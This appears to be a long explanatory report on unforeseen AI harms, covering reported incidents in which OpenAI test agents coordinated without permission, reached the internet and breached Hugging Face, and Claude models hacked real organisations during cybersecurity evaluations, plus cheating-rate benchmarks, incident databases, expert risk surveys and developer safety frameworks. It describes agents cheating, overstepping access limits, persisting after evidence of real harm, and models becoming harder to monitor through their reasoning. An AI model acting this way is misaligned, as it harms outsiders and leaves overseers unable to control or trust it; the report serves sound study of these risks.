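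OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to a tendency to cheat, which had grown during training, and a failure to give up on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer through cheating, but they wrongly inferred from published descriptions of the test that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. Many therefore continued the attack for days, which did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

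OpenAI had an early warning in late May, when one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, which they should not have been doing. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand how much they mattered. They repaired the system and testing resumed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day and announced the company's involvement on 21 July. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have triggered an alert more than a day before the breach.

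Experts disagreed about how surprising this was. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) treats such incidents as expected, while one of the outside investigators said they were surprised in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both reactions are reasonable. People had long predicted that capable agents might escape a test, but that is much vaguer than predicting that hundreds of agents would cooperate without permission.

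After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Associated Press). Two of the organisations had not noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

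In each test, a model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions ruled out internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 outside systems. The third model ended its attack when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began searching for such incidents and found the three the next day, though the earliest dated from April.

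In September Anthropic corrected this account. Its first search had missed some runs, including a fourth incident from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude's written reasoning treated the real systems as simulated. Its researchers then reran Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the harmful software, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing.

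Anthropic's audits before release gave no indication of misbehaviour this severe. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

Neither company could undo the intrusions. OpenAI isolated the main model and paused some of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Both companies had run their tests without safeguards that their customers get, and OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT setup could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. The incidents are good evidence that developers' own testing can harm outsiders, but because those safeguards were missing, they are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would cause such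 an intrusion.

### A backlog that comes from success

AI may also be having structural effects on science. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the delay moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

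Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and tests all ten. If AI raises these numbers to 20 ideas and 12 tests, the laboratory gets more done, but after a year it has 96 untested ideas. This backlog does no harm if the scientists can pick out the best ideas, but it becomes a problem if they publish ideas without testing them or spend less time checking other people's work. The survey records scientists' impressions and can't separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as a cut in laboratory staff.

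AI may also be narrowing the range of topics that science covers, an effect even harder for an individual scientist to see. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report this narrowing across science as a whole, along with career benefits for the scientists who use AI tools. Scientists who adopt AI may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that AI is the cause. If it is, the effect would never appear in a list of incidents, because each user benefits and nobody has a reason to complain.

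### How databases record intent

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. Their methods determine what counts as unintended.

The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the press, of harm or near-harm involving an AI system. An event can enter the database without any finding about intent. Separate teams of analysts later add such findings to some entries. One team, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recorded whether someone had designed or used the system to do harm and, if so, whether the resulting harm was what they intended.

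The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in the news. Its definition of an incident covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, whether or not the harm was intended. The monitor's total therefore does not show how much harm is unintended, since it includes both fraud with cloned voices and crashes of self-driving cars.

The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies risks by intent, but it covers risks that researchers have described, not actual events. It counts a risk as intentional if the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if the harm is unexpected. In its first version, in 2024, 35% of 777 risks were intentional and 37% unintentional. The other 28% were neither, usually because the source had not specified intent. If all of those were unintentional, the unintentional share would be 65%. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses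 a language model to apply the same scheme to actual events in the AI Incident Database. Its results depend on what journalists wrote and how the model classified it.

This definition blurs the distinction de Zwart wanted to preserve, because a harm that a company expects and accepts, but does not want, would count as intentional. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to classify for another reason. OpenAI did not expect it, which makes it unintentional, but the agents broke in as a means to a goal, which makes it intentional if the coder treats the AI as the actor. The scheme has a separate entry for whether a human or an AI caused the harm, so a careful reader can distinguish harms intended by humans from those intended by AIs, but a headline figure for "intentional harm" would combine them.

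Intent is often a guess. Anthropic had complete records of what Claude did and could rerun the model, yet it revised its explanation within about two months. Someone who classifies the same event from a newspaper article has much less evidence.

Press coverage can also distort the shares of deliberate and accidental harm. Suppose there are 1,000 deliberate frauds and 10,000 accidents, and the press covers one in ten of the frauds but only one in 1,000 of the accidents. A database built from press reports will contain 100 frauds and 10 accidents, so 91% of its cases will be deliberate, compared with 9% of all cases. Nobody knows the real rates of coverage, but the press is presumably more likely to report a fake video of a celebrity than an accountant's lost spreadsheet.

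*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation and health care, where formal reporting systems collect near misses as well as accidents. Near misses are useful because they are common enough to reveal a pattern before anyone is hurt. The press seldom learns of them, and even the people involved may not know, like the two organisations that had not noticed Claude's intrusion.

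### Counting cases and measuring rates

User reports can capture smaller incidents than the news does. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. A language model rated 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. But the collection can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks the complaints came from. The rate would be about one complaint per 277 tasks if there were a million tasks, and about one per 277,000 if there were a billion.

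METR's more selective *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, and 25 of these involved both overstepping and deception. Deception makes a case more interesting and therefore more likely to reach METR, so these figures don't establish that over half of misbehaving agents are deceptive.

Even when the number of runs is known, an incident rate can mislead if it counts the wrong runs. Anthropic's first search found one intrusion for every 23,500 test runs. Dividing all seven known runs by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives about one in 69 million, which makes the risk look almost 3,000 times lower. But the wider search included many tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. The first figure is a better guide to the risk in a badly isolated hacking test, and neither applies to ordinary use. The Next Web's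 *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few other developers could carry out such a search, so a company that reports no incidents may not have looked as hard.

A standard test avoids part of this problem by giving every model the same tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work. Its score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table gives results for eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато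 менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates vary widely, and the differences within Google are nearly as large as those between companies. Making agents capable evidently does not have to produce cheating on this scale. But even at 0.8% a run, an agent given 100 independent tasks like these would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

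Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how closely the scenarios resemble their own work. The choice of tasks greatly affects the results. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models attempt 23 hacking tasks and found that 37.1% of their apparent successes involved cheating. Earlier audits of Cybench, a widely used set of such tasks, had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successes. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the overall rate but did not eliminate cheating, and four models cheated more. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cases.

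A cheating rate also weights a deleted file and an attack on a company equally. Suppose each minor complaint in the collection of 3,607 cost $100, each significant one $10,000 and each severe one $1 million. The 121 severe complaints would then account for 95% of the total loss of about $127 million. A single $1 billion accident would cost nearly eight times as much as all the complaints together, and a collection of this size could easily contain no such accident even if one were likely within a few years.

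## How well developers and experts foresee harm

Developers cannot use past incidents to estimate how likely an accident is if nothing like it has happened before. They have to rely on their own judgement or that of outside experts.

### Researchers and their own work

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at North American universities about the unintended consequences of their research. Eighteen had seen unintended consequences from their own work. All 20 thought researchers should consider such consequences in advance, but none did so as a regular part of their work. Ten admitted to spending too little time on it, and four to spending none.

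The developers usually found out about a problem after other people had tried their work. One put a prototype language system online, expecting few people to notice, and received over a million inputs from people trying to make it fail. Another changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the work.

Some researchers had not looked for harm earlier because they thought that research meant to do good needed less scrutiny, or that their work was too obscure for anyone to misuse. Several relied on their university's ethics board, but American rules bar these boards from considering a study's wider effects on society. Students expected their supervisors to spot problems, while some professors assumed that students had learned to do so in ethics courses. One researcher had not anticipated that a computer vision project they worked on would make it easier for the National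 Security Agency to spy on people, but said this was more or less why the project had been funded.

Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, and only nine of the participants worked mainly in AI. AI companies have more formal processes, such as the tests OpenAI ran before it released GPT-5.6. Hardly any of the researchers interviewed had tried to foresee harm, so the interviews also don't show how well researchers can do it.

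### Making researchers look

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. It replaced the statement with a checklist the following year. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of the statements and found that they mostly covered familiar subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and that some were much more specific than others. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst et al., 2022), which collected the statements from the whole conference, concluded that researchers needed better incentives and clearer guidance.

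Researchers interviewed by Do and colleagues considered such statements superficial. Authors tend to think about consequences when they write up a study, which is too late to change its design, and one participant said that most reviewers ignore the statements when deciding whether to accept a paper. Neither analysis of the NeurIPS statements compared them with what the research later led to, which would be the most direct test of foresight.

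Other researchers have built tools that prompt developers with examples of harm. BLIP, which Pang and other colleagues presented in 2024, collects undesirable consequences of past technologies from online articles. In two studies, 15 computer scientists listed more consequences, and more varied ones, with BLIP than from memory or by searching online. Zijie Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a similar tool, *Farsight*, on 42 people who were building AI prototypes. After using it, the participants were better at identifying harms on their own.

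AHA!, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2023), pairs a way an AI system could fail with a group of people it might affect, then asks a language model and paid members of the public to describe the harm. This produced 4,113 harms for five proposed systems. Nine professionals who assess AI systems found some harms they thought they would have missed, but pointed out that using the tool could mean reviewing harms instead of imagining them. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each harm would need nearly 70 hours for one system.

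A longer list of possible harms may include more of the real ones but also more false alarms, so it isn't always a better forecast. Suppose a system will cause five serious harms. A team working from memory lists ten possible harms, including two of the five. With a tool, it lists 100, including four of the five. The team now misses one real harm instead of three, but real harms make up only 4% of its list, down from 20%. The longer list is better if each possibility is easy to check, as with Critch and Russell's email assistant, but worse if the team has time to investigate only ten of the 100.

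### Whether the harms were foreseeable

The Computing Community Consortium, an American group that promotes computing research, argues that developers could have foreseen many of the harms they missed. Its white paper, *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (Bliss, Butler et al., 2024), calls such harms "willfully unforeseen". Companies reward employees for the benefits of their code, and universities reward academics for papers and grants, so few people have a reason to look for problems. The people a technology will affect can often see the harm easily, but developers seldom ask them. The paper's examples include hiring software that reproduced sexist and racist practices.

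In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) quote the US National Academies' statement that experts of all kinds have "an almost unblemished record of incorrectly forecasting" the long-run consequences of new technology. They add that people often cannot predict harmful side effects until a technology is in wide use.

Bliss and colleagues use social media to show that people failed to look for harm, while Cuéllar and colleagues use it to show that looking would not have helped much. Neither paper counts how often predictions succeeded or failed, and anyone choosing cases in hindsight can find plenty of both.

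The two views conflict less than they seem to, because foreseeing how a harm could happen is much easier than predicting whether it will. Bliss and colleagues point out that self-driving cars could use less fuel per mile and still raise total emissions if people travel more. If the cars use 20% less fuel, emissions rise only if people drive over 25% further. A developer can reasonably be expected to think of this possibility and track mileage, but nobody could predict with much confidence whether mileage would rise by 10% or 40%.

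The interviews support Bliss and colleagues on the first kind of foresight, since researchers who never look for harms will miss even obvious ones. Cuéllar and colleagues are probably right about the second kind, and precautions that do not depend on a forecast are more useful there. For example, if a service collects personal data only from users who agree to it, a breach will expose fewer people even if nobody foresaw how the attackers would get in.

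### Forecasts of AI progress

People have made many precise forecasts of what AI would be able to do, and some can now be checked. Todd, who writes about AI and had expected faster progress than most people did, scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table gives some of the results.

| What people forecast | Who | Forecast | Outcome |
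|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person needs | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
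| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd attributes many of his own errors to doubting that a recent acceleration would last.

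Not every forecast was too low. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described extremely rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. The misses in the table are not independent. Someone who underestimated the general trend would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together, so the six misses are closer to one large mistake than to six separate ones.

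Underestimating the speed of AI progress can leave developers unprepared for harm. A company might expect AI to become capable of a serious cyberattack in four years and plan to finish its defences in three. If progress is twice as fast as it expected, the defences will be a year late. Predicted dates for such dangers should therefore be moved earlier if they assumed slow progress.

Predicting what AI can do is different from predicting how much harm it will cause. Most forecasters thought AI would not have large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right, even though the same people underestimated what AI could do. Harm also depends on who uses a system, what it can access and how well others defend themselves. Someone who had predicted GPT-4o's test scores perfectly would not have known that an update would make it flatter its users.

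AI may soon improve forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professionals did better than the ten best AI forecasters, but by a small margin that could easily be due to chance.

Alexander considers it an open question whether AI can do as well on conditional forecasts, which predict how one event would change the chance of another. A developer needs such a forecast to estimate how much releasing a model would raise the risk of an accident. These forecasts are hard to score because the developer either releases the model or holds it back, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

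### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT, is the most detailed recent attempt to measure how much weight experts give to different harms from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

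To qualify as an expert, a person needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. The other participants nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. Nearly four in five participants were from North America or Europe, and only nine reported working for a leading AI company.

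Each expert rated only risks within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of 24 risks in two possible futures. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts' average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. If companies and governments took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the average was still more than 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

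| Risk | How the harm arises | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse, unwanted AI behaviour or malfunction | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | Mostly structural | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes | Unwanted AI behaviour | About 17% | 9% |
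| Competition between developers or states | Structural | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information that AI spreads inadvertently | Unwanted AI behaviour | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The experts therefore considered catastrophe somewhat more likely from misuse than from AI systems acting against people's wishes, but the difference is small. The average for weapons and cyberattacks has a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the figure for unwanted goals. The two groups of experts also overlapped only partly, so some of the difference may come from who answered. The top category, dangerous capabilities, combines deliberate and accidental harm, so we can't tell from the study how the experts would have divided the total between the two.

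In a separate question, all 272 experts picked up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Two of the top three were forms of misuse. But if everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the leading concern had only about twice the support expected by chance.

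### What the averages hide

The typical expert's estimate may differ from the 10% average. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the average is 10.8%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks with no historical record, such as AI pursuing its own goals. The individual answers range more widely than the confidence intervals, which describe how precisely the study measured the average.

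The word "catastrophic" also covers everything from a loss of $100 billion over five years to human extinction. The lower end is $20 billion a year, and the team raised the threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that annually. In an earlier forecasting tournament, which counted only events that killed at least 800 million people, the estimates for 2030 were far lower. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is therefore compatible with a very small risk of extinction.

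The 18 risks should not be combined as if they were independent, which would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this because the same event could fall under several headings. For example, a war fought with AI weapons might count as competition between states, concentration of power and a failure of governance.

The study's use of five levels may also have raised the estimates. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide probability among a list of categories lean towards giving each an equal share. This bias is particularly strong when people know little about the subject. With five levels, an equal share is 20%, which is close to the highest averages in the study. Splitting "catastrophic" into two levels would probably have raised its total, as with the unpacking effect.

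MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cites American dam safety guidelines in support. Engineers can estimate how often dams fail from past failures, whereas Saeri and colleagues say that their own figures summarise belief and are not real-world frequencies. Such beliefs are still a good reason to investigate a danger, but a threshold meant for measured risks does not directly apply to them.

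The experts thought pragmatic measures would roughly halve the largest risks. This estimate is also uncertain because the survey did not specify the measures, so one expert may have imagined a few extra tests and another an international treaty.

### Which experts to ask

People who choose to study a danger are more likely to think it serious. The experts in the MIT study selected themselves twice, first by choosing their field and then by choosing to answer. About a fifth of those invited took part. If respondents put a risk at 20% on average, but non-respondents would have put it at 5%, the average for everyone invited would be 8%.

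A survey of AI researchers in general avoids some of this problem, but its results are hard to interpret for another reason. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Their lower estimates might reflect better judgement or less familiarity with the arguments.

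Specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Superforecasters have good records in other fields, but they made the largest errors about AI progress in Todd's comparison, so their record elsewhere is a weaker reason to trust them on AI than it once seemed. These errors do not show that their estimates of harm are too low, because they could have been wrong about the technology and right about how well society copes with it.

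### How the question changes the answer

Before 2024, the usual source for expert opinion was a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In 2023 the group questioned 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of consequences as bad as human extinction. For one wording, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, and a writer could truthfully report either as the experts' view. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because AI has changed so much since.

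*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a version of that question to people attending an event about AI at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. The two surveys asked different people, more than two years apart, and the new question specified "unimpeded" AI progress and offered ranges instead of a blank space. Nobody can tell how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

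The same survey answers can produce different forecasts, depending on the analysis. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes how AI Impacts turned a few numbers from each respondent into a full forecast of when AI would reach various milestones. This required judgement about which curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

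Organisations can also make mistakes when they report forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel presented in *Introducing LEAP*, first reported that the experts gave a scenario of rapid AI progress a 23% chance of coming true by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match to what had happened. Someone who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would have given the same answer. The institute corrected its report after a reader pointed out the error.

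Statements by individual researchers are harder still to compare. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at more than 10%, after a colleague resigned over similar concerns (CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports this estimate and two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but did not give a time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

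If the annual risk is constant, Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while Williams's 70% over three years is about 33% a year. Their annual estimates therefore differ by a factor of about 30, much more than the factor of seven between 10% and 70%. Some of the gap comes from Williams's condition, since Hubinger may have assumed that governments would act.

Researchers can answer questions about policy without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The result is evidence of how worried researchers are and what they want, but not of how likely a catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% might support a slowdown because the stakes are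 so high, while one who puts it at 20% might oppose it because rivals would continue.

### Scoring forecasts of rare harm

Todd could show that forecasters were wrong about FrontierMath because AI models were tested on it. Catastrophes from AI are too rare to check forecasts about them in the same way. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 20% chance over five years and another gives it 2%. The first expert then gives five years without a catastrophe an 80% chance, and the second gives it 98%. If no catastrophe happens, someone who trusted the two experts equally at the start should think there is only a 55% chance that the second is right.

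Asking experts about several risks makes it easier to judge which of them to trust, if the risks are independent. If the two experts disagreed in the same way about ten independent risks and none occurred, confidence in the second expert should rise to about 88%. The risks in the MIT study overlap too much for that, so five years without any of them occurring would be much weaker evidence.

Smaller harms offer a better test. The experts also estimated the probability of "substantial" harms, which included up to 99 deaths or losses of up to $100 million, and the study's data are public. Such harms are common enough that researchers could check by 2030 who had predicted them well. Those experts would deserve somewhat more trust about catastrophes, although someone can predict small accidents well and large ones poorly. Researchers would also have to decide which of the two futures had come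 about, since by then some companies and governments will have taken extra precautions and others will not have.

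## How cautious AI developers should be

Developers must decide how cautious to be long before anyone can check the experts' forecasts. Some people in the industry think companies should build quickly and fix what goes wrong. Most leading companies have promised to add specific safeguards once their models reach certain abilities. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist now also want the whole field to slow down.

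### Build, watch and repair

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in September 2026 that people should treat AI safety primarily as an engineering problem, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is An Engineering Challenge* (2026). He also wanted governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of hypothetical harm, and compared AI with cars, which became safer as they developed (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*).

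The comparison with cars has some force. Americans die on the roads less than a tenth as often per mile driven as they did in the early 1920s. Much of that improvement came from studying crashes, which would not have been possible if the country had refused to allow cars until they were safe.

The philosopher Max More turned this outlook into a rule, the proactionary principle, which he first published in 2004. It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict it. They must count the benefits that a restriction would prevent and rely on scientific evidence rather than public fear. Gans found that waiting provides no information about a harm that only use can reveal, which supports More's position. The argument of *AI as Normal Technology* also supports it, because slow adoption would leave time for repairs.

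But engineers could improve cars gradually because each crash was easy to see and hurt only a few people. Even then, the US government played a part, setting its first general car safety standards in the late 1960s, more than half a century after American companies began selling them.

For a fault that does steady damage, the total is

damage = r × (d + f)

where r is the damage per day, d is the number of days before anyone notices, and f is the number of days it takes to fix. Suppose a fault costs $1 million a day, goes unnoticed for 60 days and takes two days to fix. The total is $62 million. An instant repair would save $2 million, while noticing the fault in half the time would save $30 million. Good engineers help most with f, but for harms that nobody has described, d is usually the larger number.

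Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein that companies should not ship models they cannot control, and he supported outside auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). At a summit in Scotland he said, "If it's not ready, just hold it back" (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents*). This advice would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were in a test and not in a product.

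Nvidia's answer is better containment. In late September it released a system that isolates agents from files and networks they don't need and monitors them from outside. The company says the system can stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave, and an Nvidia executive said it could have prevented the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, since a barrier works whatever the agent intends. Containment would not have helped with the GPT-4o update, which did harm by talking to users, as OpenAI had permitted it to do.

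Developers also cannot repair a model that other people have copied, so Huang's approach works least well for open-source models. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*, reports that Huang called AI "completely in our control" during a tour of Europe on which he promoted such models.

Huang puts the chance that the world will end by 2030 at 0%, but no argument is strong enough to justify that number. Someone who is 99% sure of the reasoning, and would put the risk at 1% if it were wrong, should estimate the overall risk at 0.01%. In a population of eight billion, that is an expected loss of 800,000 lives.

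### Conditions set in advance

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, a promise to add safeguards when tests show that a model has reached a certain level of a dangerous ability, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google followed within nine months.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a fairly typical example. OpenAI chose to track AI's ability to help make biological and chemical weapons, to hack, and to improve AI itself. To qualify for tracking, a danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm had to be instant or impossible to remedy.

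OpenAI then defined two levels for each ability. A model is rated "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For example, a model is rated High if it can carry out a whole hacking attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself.

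OpenAI staff test each new model, and a group of internal advisers reviews the results. If the model is rated High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it is rated Critical, OpenAI must have them during development, since a thief or the model itself could do harm before release. The advisers make a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

This approach is attractive because people can agree on it even if they disagree about the future. Someone who expects AI to be able to design a bioweapon in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2045 can still agree on what a company should do when a test shows that its model can. The company also makes the promise before it has a finished model and expected revenue to lose.

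A framework of this kind gives little protection against a harm that nobody has described, because a danger has to be measurable to be listed. The three abilities on the list did not cover GPT-4o's flattery or GPT-5.6's deletion of files. OpenAI kept a second list of abilities to research, such as a model's ability to hide what it can do when tested, but set no thresholds for them.

One reply is that tracking these abilities covers many harms, because a model that cannot hack cannot do anything that requires hacking, whether or not anyone has described it. The safeguards are also broader than the tests that trigger them. A monitor that OpenAI installs to catch hackers may also catch an agent making an unauthorised payment. This reply is fair for harms that come from great ability, but it does not cover harms from weak models that many people use. Critch and Russell's email assistant, for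 example, would pass every test in the framework.

A second problem is that companies can rewrite their own promises once they become hard to keep, which makes those promises worth much less than binding ones. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, though it must say so publicly. Time reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause would achieve little while competitors carried on.

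Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts much of this criticism. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he writes that frameworks such as OpenAI's should become "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

### Slowing down

Pachocki published the essay in September, about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up its models at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards.) He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared standards.

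Pachocki's argument applies to harms that nobody has described. He calls large training runs experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them, and he doubts that anyone will soon have a theory of how a model's values carry over to unfamiliar situations. Developers therefore depend on watching what models do. OpenAI's main method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. If he is right, faults are taking longer to notice while the damage they could do is increasing.

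Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached a similar conclusion a few days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason he gives is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. He also thinks that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

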